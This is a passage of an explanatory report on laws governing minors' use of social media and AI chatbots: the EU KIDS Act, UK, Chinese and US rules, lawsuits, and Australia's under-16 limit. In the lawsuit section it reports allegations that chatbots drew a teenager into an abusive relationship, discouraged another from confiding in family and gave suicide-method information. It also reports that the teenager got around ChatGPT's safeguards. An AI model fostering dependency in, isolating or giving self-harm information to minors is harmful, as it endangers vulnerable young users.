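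The proposal would regulate how chatbots relate to minors as well as the content of their replies. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors. Article 14 would prohibit features that simulate a relationship in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Platforms and games could not switch on a built-in chatbot automatically or encourage minors to use it. By default, a chatbot could not use what a minor had told it in earlier conversations, except where safety required it.

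*Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) explains why the test would be hard to apply. A chatbot might tell a lonely child that it missed her, promise always to be there, and invite her to come back whenever she feels misunderstood. No single message is clearly harmful, but months of them could lead her to rely on the chatbot at the expense of other people. A company would have to predict this before launch, for 10-year-olds and 17-year-olds alike, and decide when comfort becomes dependency. Roeingh adds that Article 14 does not expressly address how companies train their models, although much of the models' agreeable manner comes from training. Compliance with a rule against the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues counted would be far easier to check than compliance with a rule against dependency.

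The limit on memory involves a trade-off. Remembering earlier conversations makes an AI companion feel closer to the user, but it can also help the companion recognize a crisis, for example if the user mentioned suicidal thoughts the day before.

The very largest companies would have to send a compliance plan to the Commission and to an independent auditor, and the Commission could order changes after reading the auditor's report. Suspected breaches would lead to investigations of no more than 90 days, and fines could reach 6% of global annual sales.

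The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments negotiate, still have to agree on the text, and negotiations in the Council have only just begun. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Länder haben Bedenken zum Kids Act*, reported in late November that Estonia rejects age limits, that several countries dislike the mini accounts, and that Germany and others have doubts about making parents prove custody online. Ireland, which chairs the negotiations, has since proposed a first set of changes. According to *Irland will Sperrstunde im Netz einführen* (Meineck, 2026), these would close social media and video platforms for at least eight hours each night to anyone who cannot prove they are an adult. Platforms would also have to use anonymised data to evaluate whether their measures improve young people's safety and mental health. If platforms published the results, they could provide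 some of the evidence researchers have lacked.

The Irish draft would also require chatbots to record signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or psychosis and send guardians early warnings. Meineck objects that a teenager whose parents cause her distress would have to fear the chatbot reporting her to them. The social workers and therapists in Cha's study had much the same worry. The draft leaves the most disputed subjects, including the age threshold, almost untouched.

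### Britain and China

Britain divides oversight between regulators whose responsibilities partly overlap, as Slaughter and May's *Protecting children online* explains. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces privacy law, expects any service that under-18s are likely to use to follow its Children's Code. Under the code, which has applied in full since September 2021, companies are expected to put children's best interests first, set privacy protections high by default, and avoid nudging children into giving up more data than necessary. The code also describes what children in five age bands, from "pre-literate" to "approaching adulthood", can typically understand. It thus applies developmental research without requiring proof that a particular child was vulnerable.

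However, the Children's Code covers only the use of personal data, so it can apply to a feed based on a child's viewing history but not to a fake countdown that uses no personal data. The regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million in 2023 for breaches of data protection law, including letting more than a million under-13s use the app without their parents' consent.

Since July 2025 the Online Safety Act 2023 has required services that children are likely to use to protect them from harmful material, including content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Companies must first assess the risks to children of different ages and consider features that affect how much children use the service, such as autoplay. Content that the Act does not name counts as harmful if it presents a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children. Ofcom, the communications regulator,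 enforces the Act and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

China depends much more on direct limits. Since 2021 companies have been allowed to offer minors online games only from 8 to 9 pm on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. National regulations in force since January 2024 require games, video and social media services to limit minors' time and spending. In December 2025 China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI. They would require a guardian's consent before a service offers emotional companionship to a minor, and would prohibit companion services from obstructing users who want to leave. Direct limits are simple to enforce because nobody has to prove harm, but this also means the government doesn't have to check whether they help.

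### The United States: speech or product?

American federal law does more to protect children's data than to protect children from manipulation. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. It applies to services aimed at children and to those that know a user is under 13, so a general-audience service has fewer duties if it does not ask users' ages. The Federal Trade Commission tightened the rules in 2025 to require separate consent before companies share children's data with others for purposes such as advertising.

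The FTC can also act against unfair practices, but under a stricter definition than the one it relied on in 1978. It must show a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. A child's immaturity helps show that the injury was hard to avoid, but the agency still has to show the injury, which is easiest when the loss is financial. In 2022 Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $245 million over designs that led players, including children, into unwanted purchases.

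Several states have gone further. In 2024, New York and California passed laws that require parental consent before platforms can show minors "addictive feeds", which rank posts using data about the user. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for suicidal users and to refer them to crisis services. Every three hours, companies must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break.

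The US Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024. The bill would have required platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harms such as compulsive use, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Senators reintroduced it in 2025, and two of them also proposed a ban on companion chatbots for minors.

Many of these state laws face court challenges under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to regulate speech. Companies argue that a feed is speech because choosing which posts to show resembles a newspaper editor's work. States reply that a feed is a product feature, like a slot machine's timing, and that limiting it suppresses no one's message.

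In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted much of the companies' argument. It said that a platform expresses itself when it arranges posts according to its own content standards, but it did not decide whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. TikTok's feed may be close to that, if it shows a girl sad videos because she paused on them and not because anyone at TikTok judged them worth showing. In 2025, at an early stage of the case, a federal appeals court let most of California's feed law stand, partly because whether a feed counts as expression depends on how it works. The court blocked a provision requiring platforms to hide the number of likes from minors by default.

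The editor argument is also risky for the companies. Section 230, a 1996 law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. In 2024, another appeals court considered the case of Nylah Anderson, a 10-year-old who died after attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had allegedly recommended to her. The court held that Section 230 did not protect the recommendation because it was TikTok's own speech.

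Whether a court treats a design feature as speech or as a product feature determines how much evidence a state needs to regulate it. When California tried to ban the sale of violent video games to minors, the Supreme Court treated the games as speech and struck the law down in 2011. California had studies linking the games to aggression, but the effects were small and the studies did not show a direct causal link. The court said that the state bore the risk of uncertainty and that "ambiguous proof will not suffice". The research on social media and mental health, with its small average effects and disputed causes, would probably fail that test too. If a court treated autoplay or a night-time notification as a product feature, a state would need much less evidence. Rules against fake deadlines should survive under either classification, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading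 commercial claims.

### Verdicts and settlements

People suing platforms have mostly challenged design instead of posts, to avoid Section 230. In the first such case to reach a jury, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. said that using YouTube and Instagram from early childhood left her addicted and depressed. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, with Meta to pay 70%. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. That same week a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about its platforms' safety for children. Meta said it would appeal. The states' settlement with Meta and New York's disputed lawsuit against TikTok, both described earlier, also concern design.

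A verdict for one person does not settle the scientific dispute. The Los Angeles jurors had to decide whether the companies' negligence was more likely than not a substantial factor in one young woman's harm. Like Molly Russell's coroner, they could find a causal link in one case whatever the average effect on girls. They did not have to identify which feature harmed her, so the verdict is weak evidence about infinite scroll or autoplay in particular.

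The chatbot cases have produced less law so far. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in Florida in 2024. She alleged that a character on the service had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the case to proceed and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the output as speech. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several similar ones, so no jury has ruled on the allegations.

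The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about suicide methods. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that ChatGPT repeatedly directed him to sources of help, and that he got around its safeguards, violating its terms of use.

### Who should have to prove what?

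Each kind of law demands different proof about young people:

| Rule | What has to be shown | Who has to show it |
|---|---|---|
| EU consumer law | The practice would distort an average child's choices | Regulator or claimant |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | The system exploits age, and significant harm is at least likely | Regulator |
| Digital Services Act | The platform did too little about risks to minors | Regulator, largely from the platform's own records |
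| Online Safety Act (UK) | How the service's risks affect children of different ages | Company first, then Ofcom |
| KIDS Act (proposed) | The service is safe by design for minors | Company |
| FTC unfairness rule | Substantial injury that children cannot reasonably avoid | FTC |
| First Amendment, if a feed is speech | A direct causal link to harm | The state defending its law |
| Negligence lawsuit | The design contributed to this person's harm | Claimant |

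Few of these rules require evidence that minors are easier to influence than adults. Most set an age cutoff of 13 or 18. Regulators therefore avoid a difficult argument about 16-year-olds, who reason about as well as adults when calm, but nobody has to justify the cutoff for each feature.

The strongest argument for putting the burden of proof on companies is that they hold the data and can run the experiments. TikTok could compare two versions of its feed on millions of users, while outside researchers had to rely on a few dozen invented accounts. The evidence on harm is also so uncertain that whoever bears the burden is likely to lose. The Commission's expert panel therefore wanted providers to show that a service is safe before children may use it. Tech Policy Press' *Europe Wants Platforms to Prove They Are Safe for Children* says present law instead requires regulators to show that a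 platform causes harm. That overstates the change, because the Commission can already act on a poor risk assessment without showing that anyone was harmed.

The main difficulty is that nobody has defined what would count as proof that a service is safe. A company could declare its app safe because a large trial found no average effect, even if a minority of users fared much worse. If the law required that nobody be harmed, no service that lets people contact each other could pass. Small companies could hardly afford such trials. Mitchell Rutledge of CCIA Europe, a lobby group for technology companies, complains that the KIDS Act leaves technical standards to later rules, so Europeans would have to trust a system before knowing how it works. Critics on the other side doubt that the burden of proof really shifts to platforms. Simeon de Brouwer of the campaign group European Digital Rights told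 Smalley that platforms should have to prove they are safe, instead of everyone having to prove they are old enough.

Reversing the burden of proof would work best for specific claims. A regulator could require a company to test streaks before offering them to 13-year-olds and to report their effect on late-night use, sleep and attempts to quit, with separate results for the heaviest users. The KIDS Act would ban outright the features that already look worst.

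## Should access depend on age?

A regulator enforcing an age limit has to show only that a user was too young, not that a feed harmed anybody. But the limit also excludes young people who would have come to no harm. The KIDS Act would set its main age at 15, and Australia has chosen 16. Many children's rights groups would rather change the services than keep young people out of them.

### Sixteen, thirteen or redesign

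Supporters of a limit at 15 or 16 argue that staying off social media is easier for children when their classmates do the same. Jonathan Haidt, who wants no social media before 16, points out that a girl who stays off Instagram alone misses whatever her classmates arrange there, so her parents give in. She wouldn't miss out if the whole class waited. The Australian government presents its limit as a way to delay exposure to online harm during adolescence. When critics said the limit wasn't working, the government compared it with the minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026).

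The co-chairs of the European Commission's expert panel, Fegert and Melchior, prefer a floor of 13 across the EU, with access widening in stages:

| Age | Recommended use of social media, games and similar services |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | None, and as little screen time as possible |
| 3–5 | Only alongside a caregiver, with time limits |
| 6–9 | With parental consent and supervision, and time limits |
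| 10–12 | The same, with parental control software |
| 13–15 | Increasingly independent use of age-appropriate services |
| 16–18 | Independent use of age-appropriate services |

Under this scheme, under-13s could use such services only with a parent's consent or for education. Governments could set their own higher age limits, but would have to keep evaluating them and reconsider them once services were safe by default. Fegert and Melchior are less clear about why the line falls at 13. They write that developmental sensitivities and the effects of platform design combine most acutely at ages 10 to 12, but also call 13 to 15 "a stage of peak developmental vulnerability". If the second description is right, a minimum age of 13 admits young people just as they become most vulnerable. Fegert and Melchior would reply that 13-year-olds should have access only to services that limit infinite scroll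 and recommendations. The scheme therefore depends on redesigning services at least as much as on the age limit.

The third position is to redesign platforms rather than restrict access by age. Its supporters include Amnesty International and 5Rights, a charity that campaigned for Britain's Children's Code. In October 2024 more than 140 Australian and international experts and organisations signed an open letter calling a ban "too blunt an instrument". They argue that if profiling and endless feeds cause the harm, removing those features protects a 17-year-old as well as a 14-year-old, whereas an age limit leaves the product unchanged for teenagers when they turn 16.

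### What happened in Australia

Australia's limit took effect on 10 December 2025. Platforms must take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from holding accounts. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, applies this rule to ten platforms, including Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Courts can fine a platform up to A$49.5 million, but young people and their parents face no penalty. The law covers only accounts, so a 14-year-old may still watch whatever a platform shows to people who haven't logged in.

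eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares the answers of 803 young people aged 10 to 15, and their parents, just before the limit began and again in March and April 2026:

| | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
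| Said most people their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parent unaware of their social media use (users only) | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Out of every 100 young people in the survey, 52 had an account before the age limit. Three months later, 37 of them still had one, 13 had none, and two gave unclear answers. Of the 13 without accounts, ten still used a restricted platform, as guests or through somebody else's account, and only three had stopped. Five of the 48 who had no account before the limit had gained one.

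Keeping an account was often easy. Among those who still had one, 50.2% said a platform hadn't asked them to confirm their age, 37.1% said their account already gave their age as 16 or over, and 18.2% had been wrongly passed by an age check. Fewer had used a trick such as make-up or someone else's ID (12.0%), a parent's help (10.9%) or a VPN to disguise their location (7.4%). According to eSafety's compliance update *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), some platforms let under-16s repeat the same age check until they passed.

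The survey has no comparison group. The participants were a few months older the second time, and account ownership normally rises with age, so the limit may have had a slightly larger effect than the figures show. But some participants may also have been less willing to admit to having an account once the law barred platforms from giving them one, which would make the limit look more effective than it was.

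Barnes and colleagues tried to isolate the law's effect by comparing adolescents just under 16 with those just over 16, since the two groups should otherwise be similar. They followed up 408 adolescents and found that more than 85% of the under-16s still used restricted platforms. Depending on the age group, 15 to 19% of under-16s had used a fake account and 9 to 29% had used someone else's.

We can learn almost nothing from the comparison at the age line, though. The estimated difference in daily use was five percentage points, with a plausible range from 92 points one way to 83 the other. The range is so wide because only 87 participants were close enough to their sixteenth birthday to be included. The researchers designed the study to detect a fall of 45 points, far more than anyone could reasonably expect in three months. The method would also miss the change that Haidt hopes for, since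 15- and 16-year-olds sit in the same classrooms and a new habit in one group would spread to the other.

A simpler comparison is more favourable to the law. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, while it rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. That suggests the limit had some effect, but the older group had only about 100 people, who may have differed from the younger group in other ways.

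Perceptions changed more than behaviour. In the eSafety survey, the share of parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allow fell from 22.6% to 17.3%, and fewer young people thought those without social media were missing out. Vijayakumar, Sawyer and Lin (2026) also polled Australian parents and concluded that the law seemed to be changing their views and practices. Supporters of a collective limit hope to see changes like these first.

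The fall in parental awareness may have the same cause. Parents who hear that under-16s can no longer have accounts may assume the problem is solved and stop asking. Awareness fell only among parents of girls and parents of 10- to 12-year-olds, the youngest group, for whom supervision matters most. The figures would look the same if young people were hiding their use, so the survey can't be used to determine which explanation is right.

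### Did enforcement fail, or the idea?

An age limit helps only if platforms close underage accounts, young people then use the services less, and they benefit from doing so. The Australian evidence differs for each of these conditions.

Enforcement failed at closing accounts, and about seven in ten of those who had an account kept one. In March 2026 the regulator, eSafety, announced significant concerns about Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube in *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*, though it acknowledged that platforms had removed large numbers of accounts. The communications minister, Anika Wells, accused the five of doing "the absolute bare minimum because they want these laws to fail", as quoted in San Mateo Daily Journal's *Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube aren't fully complying with child account ban*. The platforms' motives are difficult to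 establish, but not asking half of the remaining account holders their age is hard to call a reasonable step.

The regulator has struggled to act on its concerns. In eSafety's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, told senators that she had no "fine-issuing button" and would have to prove systemic failures in court. Maguire (2026), in *Australian regulator says weak powers hinder social-media ban cases*, reports that by late July she thought such a case was unlikely to succeed because she could not compel platforms to produce key documents. She backed a bill that would widen her powers and let her obtain documents from the companies that carry out age checks. The strength of a limit based on "reasonable steps" depends on whether the regulator can find out which steps a company took.

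Stricter checks can change behaviour. Barnes and colleagues note that visits to pornography sites fell by 30 to 50% after Britain required age checks. Those figures include adults, and some visitors presumably returned through VPNs, whose sales surged. Teenagers also have more reason to get back onto platforms their friends use than onto pornography sites.

The difficulty in reducing use lies partly in the idea of restricting accounts, because the law still allows young people to use the platforms without one. Most of those who lost their accounts did this, and a tougher regulator could not have stopped those who watched as guests. Guest viewing is probably less risky than having an account because it offers no likes, streaks or messages from strangers, and one Australian aged 10 to 12 complained that it was limited. Watching on an adult's account may be worse, because the feed and default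 settings are an adult's. The survey found no overall change in how often young people used social media. But it asked about hours only in the second round, and the regulator hasn't yet published separate results for the ten in every 100 who lost their accounts, so it isn't known whether they spent less time on the platforms.

Nobody yet knows whether a well-enforced age limit would make under-16s better off. The regulator found little change in wellbeing, and 65.4% of the young people said the limit had made no difference to them. But so few had stopped using social media that wellbeing could hardly have changed much even if social media were very harmful. The cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward's conclusion in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study assessing early evidence of association* that "a simple ban is ineffective" fairly describes the first three months, but not what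 a well-enforced limit would do.

Later surveys may help. The regulator scheduled further rounds for June and July 2026, the end of 2026 and the end of 2027, and Barnes and colleagues planned a follow-up for December 2026. Comparing users who lost their accounts with those who kept them will be risky, because the second group probably includes the most determined users.

### Limits elsewhere

Other governments were adopting or considering age limits before the results were available. By July 2026 Indonesia had adopted a ban, and Canada was planning legislation. The British government had announced plans in June to stop platforms from offering services to under-16s. France's National Assembly had passed a limit of 15, Greece envisaged the same limit, and Sweden had proposed allowing access from the year a person turns 15. Denmark was considering a limit of 16, or younger with a parent's consent.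 Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) also lists Spain, Norway and Türkiye among the countries advancing similar laws.

Fegert and Melchior warn that different ages within the EU would leave some minors less protected and raise companies' costs, but their own proposal would allow different ages above 13. The KIDS Act's main age of 15 is meant to settle the question for the whole EU, but its supporters have not yet persuaded the member states.

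### Is there a right age?

The abilities that help people resist manipulation develop over time rather than at a particular age. Susceptibility to influence falls gradually, people can usually reason well when calm before they can judge well under pressure, and people of the same age vary widely.

This variation does not rule out a fixed age. The law uses fixed ages for driving and alcohol because assessing everyone would be slow, expensive and open to bias. A fixed driving age stops some sensible 15-year-olds from driving and allows some reckless 19-year-olds to drive. Driving laws reduce these errors by adding a test and, in many places, restrictions on new drivers that loosen over time. The panel's scheme also loosens restrictions gradually, but there is no test of whether a particular teenager can cope with TikTok.

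The alcohol comparison supports the Australian government on one point, which is that an age limit can be useful even if many teenagers evade it. Teenagers often break drinking laws, yet a 2001 review by Ruth Shults and colleagues found that when American states raised the drinking age, crashes among the affected age groups fell by about 16%. But the evidence that alcohol harms teenagers is much stronger than the evidence on social media, and a platform can turn off features such as autoplay, whereas whisky has to contain alcohol.

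The developmental argument supports a minimum age of 16 less well than its supporters suggest. Icenogle and colleagues proposed 16 only for decisions that people can make calmly, and streaks, countdowns and visible likes make calm decisions difficult. If the worry is that feeds exploit immature judgement, the same reasoning supports a minimum of 18 or older. If 18 seems too restrictive, a lower limit needs a different justification, most plausibly how much harm occurs at each age.

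Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people at each age have accounts, and that having one seriously harms 60 of the 13-year-olds, 40 of the 14-year-olds and 20 of the 15-year-olds. Raising the limit from 13 to 14 spares 60 people and excludes 940 who would not have been seriously harmed. Raising it to 15 spares another 40 and excludes another 960, and raising it to 16 spares another 20 and excludes another 980. Where to set the limit depends on how fast harm falls with age and how much the others lose by waiting.

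Evidence that harm is concentrated before the mid-teens would favour a low limit. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, the Melbourne study described earlier, estimated the greatest risks at ages 12 and 13. EducationHQ reports that Susan Sawyer, one of the researchers, suggested considering a younger age than 16 for the Australian limit. Strictly, the study's result favours a limit of 14 over 13, since a limit of 13 would admit 13-year-olds. Fegert and Melchior also cite research linking getting a first smartphone at 12, rather than 13, with more depression a year later, but that research concerns phones and may reflect differences between families.

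A minimum age of 15 best matches the evidence on susceptibility, which is fairly clear for 12- to 14-year-olds and uncertain for older teenagers. The case for 16 would be stronger if researchers confirmed the British finding that boys who used social media more than usual at 14 and 15 were less satisfied with life a year later.

All these studies look at what happens soon after use at a given age. An age limit is worthwhile only if starting later leaves people better off afterwards, rather than postponing the problems until 16. The British surveys give a reason to check this, because they found another sensitive period at 19. According to The Educator's *Earlier social media use linked to poorer teen mental health*, an Australian study has linked earlier first use with worse mental health, but families that delay use longer probably differ in other ways.

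Differences between national age limits could provide better evidence. If one country admits people at 13, another at 15 and a third at 16, researchers could compare how their 18-year-olds fare, provided the countries enforce their limits and use the same survey questions. For now, the evidence supports strong protection in the early teens more firmly than any particular age limit, and the argument for 16 rests mainly on caution.

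### Objections and replies

Keeping out under-16s requires checking adults too, and so collecting data about everyone. Reddit raised privacy concerns when it challenged the Australian law in court. Fegert and Melchior propose using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets a phone confirm its owner is over a certain age without revealing a name or birth date. They also oppose estimating age from identity documents or biometric data, which seems to rule out the selfie checks that some Australian platforms use. Their approach would remove most of the privacy problem, but somebody would still have to issue the proofs, and people without identity documents could struggle to get one.

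Young people may move to services with fewer safeguards. In the eSafety survey, use of Pinterest rose from 16.6% to 21.8% and use of BeReal, a photo-sharing app, from 0.2% to 2.2%, while messaging and online gaming became more frequent. Many parents would welcome the messaging, since it is mostly contact with friends. Messaging also rose among girls who used social media as often as before, so it does not seem to have replaced social media for them. The frequency of AI chatbot use did not clearly change, and in the study by Barnes and colleagues more participants reported a decrease in time spent with AI companions than an increase. So far, both the restriction and the displacement it would cause look modest.

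The loss of access may be greatest for teenagers who are isolated offline, such as a gay teenager in a small town or a disabled teenager who finds it hard to go out. Fegert and Melchior say minority groups are particularly vulnerable to harm online, but also that online networks can support minors, and both can be true of the same person. In the Australian survey, a small proportion found it harder to communicate or felt less connected, but only 11 of the 803 respondents were trans or gender diverse, far too few to analyse. Messaging apps remain open to these teenagers, but mainly help those who already have somebody to message. Governments should therefore give results for these groups more weight than the average when they review their age limits.

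Young people also have rights to information and a say in public life, which the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child sets out alongside their right to protection from exploitation. On 3 and 4 November 2026, Australia's High Court heard challenges from Reddit and the Digital Freedom Project, a campaign group. Both rely on the freedom of political communication that judges have found implied in the constitution. Reddit's lawyer called the law a "profound restriction on political debate" (AsiaOne, *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court*, 2026). Wells replied that the government was defending children's right to be free from harm (ABC News, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026).

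The law lets under-16s read much political discussion, but they need an account to join in. This objection is strongest for 14- and 15-year-olds, who will vote within a few years, and on services built around discussion. It is much weaker for a ten-year-old on Snapchat. The campaign group's case originally had two 15-year-old plaintiffs, Noah Jones and Macy Neyland, but they withdrew over the risk of having to pay legal costs, which suggests that young people cannot easily defend such rights. Jones's mother fears what social media does to young people, but objects that a ban leaves them ignorant of how to handle it. The panel's supervised years from 10 to 12 partly address her objection, though they depend on parents having the time.

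Finally, an age limit may relieve companies of pressure to redesign their platforms. Once a company has officially excluded 15-year-olds, it can say it has no reason to design for them, even if many still use the platform with false birth dates. The regulator, eSafety, argues that the limit has pushed the industry forward, citing Google's new age checks for its app store. But age checks restrict access without changing the feeds that users see.

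Australia applies its age limit to platforms based on the type of service they provide, so a platform can't regain its 15-year-old users just by making its feed safer. Fegert and Melchior would make national limits above 13 temporary and reconsider them as services improve. That would give companies a commercial reason to turn off infinite scroll if they wanted their 14-year-old users back.
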